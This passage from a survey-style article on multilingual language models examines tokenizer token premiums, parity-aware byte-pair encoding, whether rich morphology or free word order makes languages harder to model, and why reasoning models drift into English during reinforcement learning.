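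Comparing tokenizers within one language avoids this problem. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models with 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. The main analysis covers 29 tokenizers and measures how many bits per byte a model needs to predict a text. Unlike perplexity per token, this measure doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Within a language, an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per word was associated with a score 0.018 higher (worse), compared with typical scores of around 1.2. Tokens per word had no significant effect on how often models preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one.

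In languages missing from the training data, models tended to predict text better when their tokenizers split words into more tokens. Meister suggests that a model's predictions are suitably uncertain when unfamiliar text is split into single bytes. If the text is split into longer tokens that the model learned from another language, the model may make the wrong prediction with high confidence.

Splitting words into more tokens therefore seems to make prediction slightly harder in languages the model has learned, but the effect is much too small to explain the differences in accuracy between African languages. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) also finds that the number of tokens per word only partly explains how well a model recognises names, and that the share of a language's text covered by the vocabulary is a better predictor. The evidence that extra tokens raise costs for users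 is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce accuracy.

### Bigger vocabularies

OpenAI has greatly reduced most token premiums by enlarging its vocabulary and, most likely, learning it from more multilingual text. Churchill and Skiena's figures show the change:

| Language | GPT-2 (50,000 tokens) | GPT-4 (100,000) | GPT-4o (200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
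| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Shan, a language of Myanmar, still needs eight times as many tokens as English. Somide found the same unevenness in Meta's and Google's models. Amharic's premium per word fell from 9.68 in Llama 3.1 to 3.05 in Llama 4, and it is 2.47 in Google's Gemma 4. But N'Ko, a script for West African languages, has a premium of nearly 9 in both Llama 4 and Gemma 4. Qwen 3's premium for N'Ko is 5.96, even though its vocabulary is much smaller than Gemma 4's, so it matters which scripts the extra tokens cover.

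A larger vocabulary alone may not reduce a language's token premium, the extra tokens it needs compared with English. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* reports on about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. Enlarging their vocabularies did not reduce the premiums, presumably because English also needs fewer tokens with a larger vocabulary. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language did reduce the premiums.

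Tokens for one language also leave less room in the vocabulary for others. Serval trained English–French tokenizers with 50,000 tokens each and varied only the share of French in their training text. Raising that share from zero to 25% lowered the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it from 25% to 75% made tokenized French only 2.3% shorter and tokenized English 3.8% longer.

The premium can also fall just because a tokenizer uses more tokens for English. Câmara reports that Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer built for Portuguese, has a premium of 1.61 for Guarani, compared with at least 2.11 for tokenizers meant for many languages, and concludes that Tucano encodes Guarani more efficiently. But Tucano's premium for Portuguese is 0.64, which suggests that it splits English into unusually many pieces, so Guarani may not take fewer tokens with Tucano than with the others.

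Developers can also add tokens to an existing model. Churchill and Skiena gave Llama 3.2 single tokens for characters it had previously split, and calculated the numbers that represent each one without retraining the model. In 12 low-resource languages, the last layer's activations often stayed similar to those before the change. This is promising, but similar activations don't guarantee equally good answers.

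### Merging for the worst-served language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding repeatedly merges the most common pair of adjacent tokens in the whole corpus, which favours languages with the most text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead picks each merge from the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content, measured on a set of translated sentences. The method merges the most common pair in that language and applies the merge to all the others.

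They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*μ*)

Here *c*ᵢ is the number of tokens the same text takes in language *i*, *n* is the number of languages and *μ* is the average token count across them. *G* is zero if the text takes the same number of tokens in every language. For 30 languages and 128,000 tokens, the new rule lowered *G* from 0.064 to 0.007 without making the text longer overall.

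To check whether the method made models worse, the team trained models with 3 billion parameters using a milder version of it, which makes half of its merges the ordinary way. Accuracy rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. Many scores were close to random guessing, so the test could easily have missed a small loss.

Equalizing token counts across languages doesn't guarantee that a model will learn those languages equally well. In Meister's experiments, a parity-aware tokenizer had the most equal token counts, but models using it were among the worst at predicting text compared with models using comparable tokenizers, possibly because the training text was still mostly English and the new tokens for other languages appeared too rarely for the models to learn them well. The method also cannot help languages that the developer leaves out.

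### Replacing UTF-8 or the tokenizer

Another approach is to replace UTF-8. MYTE uses codes based on morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Shani and colleagues list it among the methods that reduce the penalty for particular scripts. SCRIPT represents each character by its script and its place within that script, so tokens are less likely to contain parts of characters. In Meister's tests, tokenizers with SCRIPT split 0.1% of multi-byte characters across tokens, compared with at least 0.8% for the others. But models using SCRIPT also varied the most between languages in how well they predicted text, which Meister attributes to scripts missing from the training data.

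The byte premium remains even without a tokenizer. A model that reads bytes directly has to process 18 for नमस्ते and 5 for "hello". Petrov and colleagues found that, in models that read characters or bytes, the length of the same text differed more than fourfold between some languages.

The Byte Latent Transformer, introduced in 2024, reduces the number of steps by grouping bytes into patches. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts wherever the prediction is very uncertain. If the small model was trained on little Khmer text, its predictions may be uncertain more often and produce more patches, much as an English-centred tokenizer produces more tokens. Foroutan and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied whether such patching is fair across languages.

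## Are languages with unusual grammar harder for models to learn?

Some kinds of grammar probably make a language slightly harder for today's models to learn, but a shortage of text matters far more. Researchers have debated this since 2018, mostly for languages with rich morphology, in which each word takes many forms. Early studies found that models predicted text in these languages less well. Later studies traced much of the gap to how tokenizers split words and how researchers measured training text, but it is unclear whether these explain all of it.

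### Why rich morphology might cause trouble

An English noun normally has two forms, such as *book* and *books*, while a Turkish noun has at least 12, as Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) note in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* A single Turkish root can produce millions of different words if every possible ending is counted. Each form therefore appears less often in the same amount of text, and a model has to handle many forms it never saw in training.

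But these forms are also very regular. A model that has learned the parts of *evlerimizden*, "from our houses", can work out other words that contain them. Arnett and Bergen point out that children learn regular, transparent endings early, which would make agglutinative languages easier to learn.

Cotterell and colleagues tested the question on 21 languages of the European Parliament. They trained a separate model for each language on translations of the same speeches, so every model had to predict roughly the same content. They scored the models in bits. A model that gives the correct next character a probability of one in two needs one bit for it, and a model that gives it one in four needs two. To compare languages, they used

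bits per English character = total bits for the text / characters in its English translation

Dividing by the text's own length would make languages with longer spellings look easier. For example, Czech *puč* and German *Putsch* both mean "coup". If two models predicted the word equally well, German would look twice as easy, because the same number of bits would be divided by six letters instead of three.

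The table shows results for six of the languages. The second column gives the number of grammatical distinctions each language marks by changing the form of a word.

| Language | Distinctions marked | Bits, ordinary text | Bits, dictionary forms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| French | 30 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 94 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Lithuanian | 152 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
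| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Across all 21 languages, those with more distinctions generally needed more bits (a rank correlation of 0.59). When the team replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared, and Finnish became easier than English. The original correlation had clear exceptions. Lithuanian was about as easy as French despite marking five times as many distinctions, and German was the third hardest language.

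Dictionary forms also remove information, such as whether an event has happened yet. Finnish may have needed extra bits because its endings carry information that English leaves out, or because the models failed to predict endings that were predictable in principle. Only the second would make Finnish harder to learn, and Cotterell and colleagues left open which explanation was right.

Gerz and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap across 50 languages, with lower perplexity in fusional languages than in agglutinative ones. Their model was trained on different amounts of text in each language, but the gap remained when Arnett and Bergen reanalysed the data and corrected for this.

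### A simpler predictor

A year later, much the same team as in the 21-language study failed to reproduce its own result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, extended the comparison to 69 languages, mostly by using translations of the Bible. Not every verse exists in every translation, so they estimated the difficulty of each language with a formula that allows for gaps:

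bits for sentence *i* in language *j* = *n*ᵢ × exp(*d*ⱼ) × random error

Here *n*ᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence, regardless of language, and *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the language. If one language's *d* is 0.1 higher than another's, its model needs about 10% more bits for the same content (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105).

Difficulty had no convincing link to morphological complexity or to any of a wide range of other grammatical features. The best predictor was the number of different words in the text, followed by the text's length in characters. Morphology could still have an effect, because a language with many word forms will also have many different words. The number of different words may be a better measure of morphological complexity than a tally of grammatical categories.

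*Morphology Matters* (Park, Steimel and colleagues, 2020) again used Bible text, with 92 languages and more measures of morphology. Several of these measures did predict difficulty when the models used ordinary byte-pair encoding. When the team instead split words with tools that look for meaningful parts, the models predicted text better and morphology mattered less, which suggests that part of the problem lies in the tokenizer.

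*Morphological Typology in BPE Subword Productivity and Language Modeling* (2024) reports lower perplexity in languages whose words contain more parts, the reverse of the usual gap. Studies may disagree about the direction of the gap because perplexity depends partly on how a tokenizer splits the text.

### Three explanations for the gap

Before looking for a cause, Arnett and Bergen checked that the gap also existed in newer models. Five multilingual models, including BLOOM and Llama 2, scored better on benchmarks in fusional languages than in agglutinative ones, even after the researchers corrected for each language's share of the training text. They then compared 1,989 small models in 252 languages. Each model was trained on one language, using one million to one billion tokens, with amounts matched across languages. The models again did worse in agglutinative languages, with higher perplexity.

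Arnett and Bergen found evidence against one possible cause, that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. *Books*, for example, should be split into *book* + *s*, not *boo* + *ks*. They marked one boundary between meaningful parts in each word of a test set for 22 languages. Among words that the tokenizer split, it cut at that boundary in 66.3% of cases in agglutinative languages and 53.3% in fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Languages with better cuts did not have lower perplexity either.

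Another possible explanation was that tokenizers represent agglutinative languages less efficiently. The same text took only 3.5% more tokens on average in agglutinative languages, and the number of tokens did not predict perplexity. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for morphological type.

Arnett and Bergen then tested the remaining explanation, the amount of training text, using models that correct for byte premiums. Chang, Arnett and colleagues had trained these small models in *Goldfish*, one for each of 350 languages. They scaled the training text by the byte premium, so a language that needs three times as many bytes as English got three times as many bytes of text.

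These models had a mean perplexity of 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen concluded that morphological type does not make a language harder or easier to learn, and that differences in the amount of data explain the gap.

### Does the gap really disappear?

Agglutinative languages had 8% higher perplexity. Chance could have produced a difference of that size, but the non-significant result is not evidence that the two groups are equal.

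The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Arnett and Bergen give a *t* value of 1.180 with about 137 degrees of freedom and a *p* value of 0.077, but that *t* value corresponds to a *p* of about 0.24. A *t* of 1.78 would give 0.077, so one digit may be a misprint. The published version seems to contain the same mismatch, because a later critique quotes the same two numbers from it.

Calculated from the means and the *t* value, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 29 points of perplexity if *t* was 1.18, or from about −1 to 23 if it was 1.78. Both intervals include zero, but they also include a gap twice as large as the 11 points observed.

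In that critique, *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) object that the final test changed several things at once. Compared with the earlier small models, the Goldfish models had different tokenizers, larger vocabularies and different training data, and covered a different set of languages. Only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. To isolate the effect of byte premiums, researchers would need to train two models for each language that differ only in whether the amount of text was corrected for them.

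Arnett and Bergen's own figures give another reason for doubt. The 1,989 models that showed the gap had read equal numbers of tokens, and agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content, so on average the models had read only slightly less content in those languages. That difference seems too small to explain the gap.

Poelman and colleagues also doubt that perplexities from different languages are comparable, even on translations of the same text. A Spanish sentence might translate as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". The English model might do worse than the Spanish one on the longer version and better on the shorter one, so the result would depend on the translator. Token length also affects perplexity, because longer tokens are usually harder to predict. In Arnett and Bergen's data, tokens averaged 3.25 characters in agglutinative languages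 and 2.92 in fusional ones.

The finding about where tokenizers cut words is also weaker than it looks, because the test checked only one boundary per word. The Turkish word *arabaları* ("their cars", or "the cars" as an object) has three parts, *araba* + *lar* + *ı*, but a tokenizer that split it into *araba* + *ları* would get full marks. A tokenizer that split *gathered* into single letters would also get full marks.

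When Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary between word parts in 13 languages, tokenizers did not do consistently better on either type of language. In words with at least three parts, tokenizers found the boundary after the stem more often than the boundaries between endings in almost every language. In Hungarian, they found 71% of the boundaries after stems and 44% of those between endings. Mistakes between endings may also do more damage, because losing one letter removes half of a two-letter ending but leaves a long stem recognisable.

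None of this shows that agglutinative languages are harder for models to learn. Poelman and colleagues criticise the evidence against a difference in difficulty, but several of their objections apply just as much to the studies that found one.

### More than two types of language

Dividing languages into agglutinative and fusional hides large differences within each group. Poelman and colleagues suggest measuring how many different tokens occur next to a given token inside words. Text may be harder for a model to predict if each token has many possible neighbours. The table shows the average number of neighbours in parliamentary speeches and in web text.

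| Language | Usual type | Speeches | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | fusional | 2.12 | 5.74 |
| German | fusional | 4.04 | 8.84 |
| Greek | fusional | 4.20 | 12.20 |
| Lithuanian | fusional | 6.26 | 11.95 |
| Hungarian | agglutinative | 6.69 | 13.66 |
| Finnish | agglutinative | 7.14 | 14.49 |
| Turkish | agglutinative | not tested | 9.66 |
| Japanese | agglutinative | not tested | 7.13 |

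In the speeches, the agglutinative languages have the most neighbours per token, but Lithuanian, a fusional language, is much closer to Hungarian than to English. In web text, the agglutinative and fusional languages overlap. Turkish has fewer neighbours per token than Greek or Lithuanian, and Japanese has fewer than German. An average over agglutinative languages may therefore combine languages that pose quite different problems. Poelman and colleagues hypothesise that this measure is linked to difficulty, but the hypothesis still needs testing against models' actual performance.

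Shani and colleagues argue in their survey that rich morphology causes trouble only in combination with certain design choices. It hurts when a tokenizer breaks up recurring parts of words, when longer token sequences use up a fixed training budget, or when a shared vocabulary leaves few tokens for a language's endings. They find that gaps between languages shrink when researchers correct for these problems, though the gaps may not disappear. Their case relies partly on Arnett and Bergen's study, so it shares some of that study's weaknesses.

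Correcting for byte premium may partly correct for morphology, because long words with many endings are one reason a language takes more bytes. Giving such a language more text may well remove its disadvantage, but a language is harder if a model needs more text to do equally well in it.

### Word order and case

In languages that mark a noun's role with a case ending, speakers can often reorder the words in a sentence. In Czech, *Robot maluje kočku* means "The robot paints the cat", and a speaker can put the three words in any of the six possible orders without changing who paints whom. In English, only the word order shows who paints whom.

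Free word order might make text less predictable. Bisazza and colleagues (2021) tested this with artificial versions of English. Versions with flexible order and case endings were harder for translation models than versions with fixed order and no endings when the models had little text to learn from. According to Shani and colleagues, basic word order does not reliably predict difficulty in real languages. Languages with many case endings are harder for models that use ordinary byte-pair encoding, but the difficulty is smaller if the tokenizer keeps the endings whole.

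Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, separated word order from everything else by reordering the words of real sentences in ten European languages. They drew each new order with a probability proportional to

e^(−θ*d*)

where *d* is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original. "Robot the paints cat the" is two swaps away from "the robot paints the cat", so with θ = 1 it is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as probable as the original order. At θ = 0, every order is equally likely. The team used the same reordering for all sentences of the same length, which kept the content and vocabulary of the text unchanged and added almost no randomness.

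The more irregular the word order, the worse the models predicted the text. But as a group, languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no less affected by the shuffling than those with fixed order, such as English and French. Vocabulary was a better predictor: measures such as sentence length, word length and the share of a text made up by its 100 most common words explained an average of 79% of the variation between languages when used to predict the results for a left-out language. That agrees with Mielke and colleagues, although ten related or neighbouring languages are a small sample for such a prediction.

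### Evidence from translation models

Grammar also has some effect on larger models. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) had two translation models, Tower+ (a language model with 9 billion parameters) and Meta's NLLB-200, translate from seven languages into 52 others. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with a human translation.

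They then estimated the effect of each property of the target language, holding the others constant. Two of these properties were head-finality and word variety. Head-final languages, such as Japanese and Turkish, tend to put the main word of a phrase last, so verbs follow their objects. Word variety is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and it tends to be high in languages with rich morphology. For every property except shared script, the table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

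| Property | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| More web text in the target language | +3.3 | +6.3 |
| Same script as the source language | +5.7 | +10.4 |
| Greater word variety | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.0 |
| More head-final | −2.6 | −3.1 |

Script and the amount of text affected translation quality most, but word order also had a clear effect in both models, as did word variety in Tower+. Hirak and colleagues conclude that grammar affects translation quality even after correcting for data and script.

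This is the best recent evidence that grammar matters in models people use, but it has limits. Neither model's exact training data is known, so the team estimated the amount of text in each language from a general web corpus. The 364 language pairs contain only 52 target languages, each repeated seven times, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Most importantly, head-final languages are also unlike English, so a model that learned mainly from English might do worse in Japanese because less of what it learned carries over. A model trained mainly on Japanese might have trouble with English instead.

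Hirak and colleagues also studied how the models choose their words. A translation model usually builds a sentence from left to right, keeping only a few candidates at each step. When NLLB-200 kept seven candidates instead of one, it produced translations to which it assigned higher probability, especially in head-final languages and those with varied vocabulary. But gains in measured quality did not follow the same pattern, so a wider search is not a proven remedy.

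*Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences. After correcting for the amount of text, it found that models did modestly worse on languages with more varied vocabulary. Xhosa had both the smallest dataset and the most varied vocabulary, so it may account for much of this effect. The effect was smaller in a model with extra training on African languages.

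### Languages that no one could speak

Some linguists, most prominently Noam Chomsky, have argued that language models can learn any language equally well, including ones that humans could not. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on altered versions of English. Some versions had shuffled words, and others put a verb's grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb, a rule that no known human language uses. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English.

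Later results are mixed, as Mayer Martins and colleagues describe. Ziv and colleagues (2025) found no consistent preference for natural languages over artificial ones. Yang and colleagues (2025) found a moderate preference, but no bias against languages that break certain patterns that human languages tend to follow. Xu and colleagues (2025) found a weak bias against languages that break such patterns.

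Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers alter the text. Random shuffling makes text less predictable for any learner, so a worse score on shuffled text doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers human languages. Shuffling tokens instead of whole words also breaks up the words. In Mayer Martins and colleagues' experiments, the added harm from this was greatest in Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to consist of more tokens.

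Their own method avoids both problems, and it shows that models have trouble with irregular word order but do almost as well when every sentence is reversed. The difference between forward and reversed versions was only about 6% of the effect of full shuffling. Models therefore seem to depend on related words staying close together, and much less on which comes first. Every human language keeps related words together to some degree, so these experiments give little reason to expect large differences in difficulty between real languages.

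### Where current models struggle

Complex grammar does not seem to be the main problem. Yoruba and Igbo are among the weakest languages of the best current models, even though both use the Latin alphabet and their words change form much less than those of Finnish or Turkish. On Global MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better in Sinhala, which has its own script and marks case on its nouns, than in Yoruba or Igbo. In da Silva and Eicher's reading test, the three weakest languages were Ayacucho Quechua and Aymara, which build long words from many endings, and Fon, which hardly uses endings at all. All three have little text for models to learn from.

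Yoruba's tone marks cause a separate problem, one of spelling rather than grammar. Writers often leave the marks out, so a model learns less about each word from the same amount of text. The benchmark scores do not show how much of Yoruba's gap this explains.

A language can also look harder than it is because a model covers too many others. Chang, Arnett and colleagues compared large multilingual models from 2022 with a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. XGLM, with 4.5 billion parameters, did worse than the bigram model in 24% of its languages, and BLOOM, with 7.1 billion, did worse in 43%. The Goldfish models had only 125 million parameters and at most a gigabyte of text each, but they predicted text better overall than the large models did. The available text was therefore enough for a model to learn much of what the large models had failed to learn.

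Grammar seems most likely to matter in polysynthetic languages, such as Inuktitut, which is spoken in northern Canada. Their words contain many short parts in a row, which is where Poelman and colleagues found that tokenizers make the most mistakes. But there is little evidence about these languages. Cotterell and colleagues used only languages of the European Union, as did Mayer Martins and colleagues, and Arnett and Bergen compared only agglutinative with fusional languages.

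Inuktitut would be a good language for a proper test of whether unusual grammar makes a language harder to learn, because it has far more translated text than most languages with similar grammar. In 2020, Joanis and colleagues published about 1.3 million sentence pairs in Inuktitut and English from the debates of Nunavut's legislature. Researchers could train models on the same debates in both languages and vary the tokenizer to measure how much of any performance gap comes from the way the tokenizer splits words.

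### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no text on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could learn it from a description instead. They put material from a Kalamang grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in the prompt. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

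*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested the book's explanations and its translated example sentences separately, and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model can read the rules of an unfamiliar grammar and apply them. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar, and a small conventional translation model trained on the examples did about as well as a language model given the book.

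Explanations of grammar were more useful for tasks other than translation. A short summary of a language's grammatical features helped models judge whether sentences were grammatical and label the parts of words. For translation, the models depended on examples of the language in use, which languages like Kalamang lack.

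## Does it matter which language a model reasons in?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the user writes in another language. They usually get more answers right when they reason in English. The advantage is small over reasoning in French and very large over reasoning in Telugu or Swahili, although training can reduce it. Because the written reasoning is ordinary text, unlike the English-like activations inside the model, users can check it if they read the language it is in.

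### Asking for French and getting English

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models in 11 languages. The questions came from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students; GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; and MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems. Each prompt specified which language to reason in. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoned in the requested language on only 46% of the AIME questions. It nearly always used English when the prompt specified French, and mostly used Chinese when the prompt specified Japanese.

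To force the model to reason in the requested language, the researchers began its reasoning with a sentence in that language meaning "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", and the model continued from there. The table shows averages over the 11 languages for the two largest models, with and without this sentence.

| Model | Test | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
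| DeepSeek R1, 32B | AIME | 46% → 98% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| | GPQA | 42% → 97% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| | MGSM | 94% → 99% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | AIME | 33% → 96% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| | GPQA | 33% → 95% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| | MGSM | 83% → 99% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

The change made little difference on grade-school problems, but on AIME both models lost about a third of their correct answers. Qi and colleagues report that the loss shrinks as models grow. On AIME, this holds for the share of correct answers lost, which was 52% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and 33% for the 32-billion one, but the losses in percentage points were almost the same (9.1 and 8.5).

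### Understanding a question and reasoning about it

A model may fail on a Swahili problem because it misunderstands the Swahili or because it cannot reason in Swahili. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated the two by also testing models that read the question in Swahili but reasoned in English:

loss in understanding = accuracy on English questions − accuracy on Swahili questions, with English reasoning for both

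loss in reasoning = accuracy with English reasoning − accuracy with Swahili reasoning, on the same Swahili questions

The table shows this for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which the team had trained on 20,000 English examples of reasoning. The model scored 94.6% on the English version of the test, which has 500 mathematics problems.

| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in that language | Points lost in understanding | Points lost in reasoning |
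|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Japanese | 93.2% | 77.6% | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| Latvian | 93.6% | 70.0% | 1.0 | 23.6 |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% | 4.4 | 60.2 |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% | 23.2 | 50.2 |

The model understood Telugu problems almost as well as English ones but could rarely solve them in Telugu. Swahili was the only language in which it also had serious trouble understanding the problems.

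Larger models also did worse when they reasoned in the language of the question instead of English. On AIME, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost an average of 28.8 points. Its score in each of the nine languages was no higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's score when working entirely in English, and it was close to zero in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili.

Extra training in mathematics can widen the gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in other languages. Alibaba trained a version of Qwen 2.5 on a further trillion tokens of mathematics in English and Chinese. After the same English reasoning training, this version did slightly better than the ordinary one on French problems when it reasoned in English, but much worse when it reasoned in French, with 21.2% accuracy compared with 67.2%. Its accuracy in Chinese was also lower, at 39.8% compared with 76.2%, even though the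 extra training included Chinese.

### Why training pulls reasoning back to English

Developers teach models to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the better solutions more probable. A common method, GRPO, gives each solution the score

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

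Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a Ukrainian problem and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Six solutions are in Ukrainian, and two of those are correct. The other two are in English, and both are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct solution a score of +1 and each wrong one −1. The English solutions total +2 and the Ukrainian ones −2. Training will therefore favour English, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

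*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that switched to English when trained on grade-school problems in Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. The paper attributes such gains to the switch, but a model can also improve without switching. The same model gained almost as much in Thai (16.3 points), and 84% of the words in its reasoning were still Thai.

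The drift varied by model and language. OLMo 2, trained almost entirely on English, switched out of all five languages tested. A small Qwen model stayed in Ukrainian but not in Thai. When it was trained on easy problems in Korean, 94% of its words were Korean, but adding harder problems cut that to 14.5%. An extra reward for staying in the right language almost completely prevented the switch out of Ukrainian but reduced accuracy somewhat.

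### How far training can reduce the loss

Qi and colleagues made models reason in assigned languages, most of which the models had little training in reasoning in. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, instead trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters with 500 steps of reinforcement learning in each of 11 languages. In one set of runs, a correct answer earned a bonus if the model had reasoned in English, and in another, if it had reasoned in the language of the question. In the languages they had trained on, models rewarded for reasoning in English scored an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than those rewarded for using the question's language, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

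These averages leave out some of the hardest cases because the team rewarded a language only if the model used it in at least 2.5% of its first attempts. They set this threshold because a bonus can only reinforce something the model already does occasionally.

Swahili shows how much the training method matters. Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, describe an earlier attempt in which a model learned to stay in Swahili but its accuracy fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%. They began with a 14-billion-parameter model that already had extra training in African languages, and taught it from about 2,300 translated problems with worked solutions. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

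format × (0.5 × correct + 0.25 × similarity)

Here *format* is 1 if the response has the required parts, including an equation, and 0 otherwise. *Similarity* measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference solution in Swahili. The model solved 79.2% of 250 grade-school problems. GPT-4o solved 68.0% under the same rules, partly because it often put the answer in the wrong format. But two Swahili-speaking members of the team, who compared solutions without knowing which model wrote them, preferred GPT-4o's overall. A high similarity score does not guarantee that a student can follow the steps.

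Low-resource languages seem to gain most from examples of reasoning in the language itself. Barua and colleagues translated 1,000 English examples into each language and trained a separate model on each translation. In Telugu, accuracy on AIME was 15.3%, compared with 3.3% after training on 20,000 English examples. In French, the English examples worked slightly better.

### Switching languages partway

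Models also change language when problems get harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told models to reason and answer in the language of the question, at four levels of difficulty. On the easiest Swahili problems, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model reasoned in Swahili 89.9% of the time and got 4.5% of the answers right. On the next level, it reasoned in Swahili 1.9% of the time and got 35.7% right. It most likely did better on the harder problems because it had almost stopped reasoning in Swahili.

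Its final answers switched language too, but a model's answers don't always follow the language of its reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model never reasoned in Arabic, even when told to, yet at the hardest level it gave at least 90% of its answers in the requested language, for each of the eight languages.

Some models mix languages within one piece of reasoning. According to *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese mathematics problems but only 0.6% of its responses to English ones. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that erratic switching correlated with worse results, while switching that kept the meaning accurate correlated with better ones. The fluency of the mixture had no significant correlation with results. These correlations may not be causal, since a hard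 problem could lead to both erratic switching and a wrong answer.

### What English reasoning gains and loses

English seems to help even when the content of the reasoning stays the same. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model usually answered more accurately from an English translation of its Swahili or Telugu reasoning than from the original text.

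But a model that reasons in English must first translate the question, at least implicitly. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that although English gave better results overall, translation sometimes introduced errors that the model would probably have avoided in the original language. Hindi, for example, has separate words for a mother's father (*nana*) and a father's father (*dada*). If a model turns both into "grandfather", it may get a question about inheritance wrong. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) argues against rewarding models for reasoning that resembles English reasoning, because good reasoning in other languages can proceed differently.

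Qi and colleagues consider the language of the reasoning as important as accuracy, since users can only check what they can read. A developer could have the model reason in English and then translate the reasoning. That would suit French speakers, but they lose little accuracy when the model reasons in French. In Telugu or Swahili, where reasoning in English helps most, the translation is also more likely to contain mistakes. Accuracy probably matters more for a competition problem with a single number as its answer, but a pupil learning the method needs steps in a language they understand.

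### Answers in the wrong language

A user who can't read the reasoning may still be able to use the answer, unless that is in the wrong language too. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured how often this happens in 15 languages. Their main measure was

pass rate = responses with every line in the right language / all responses

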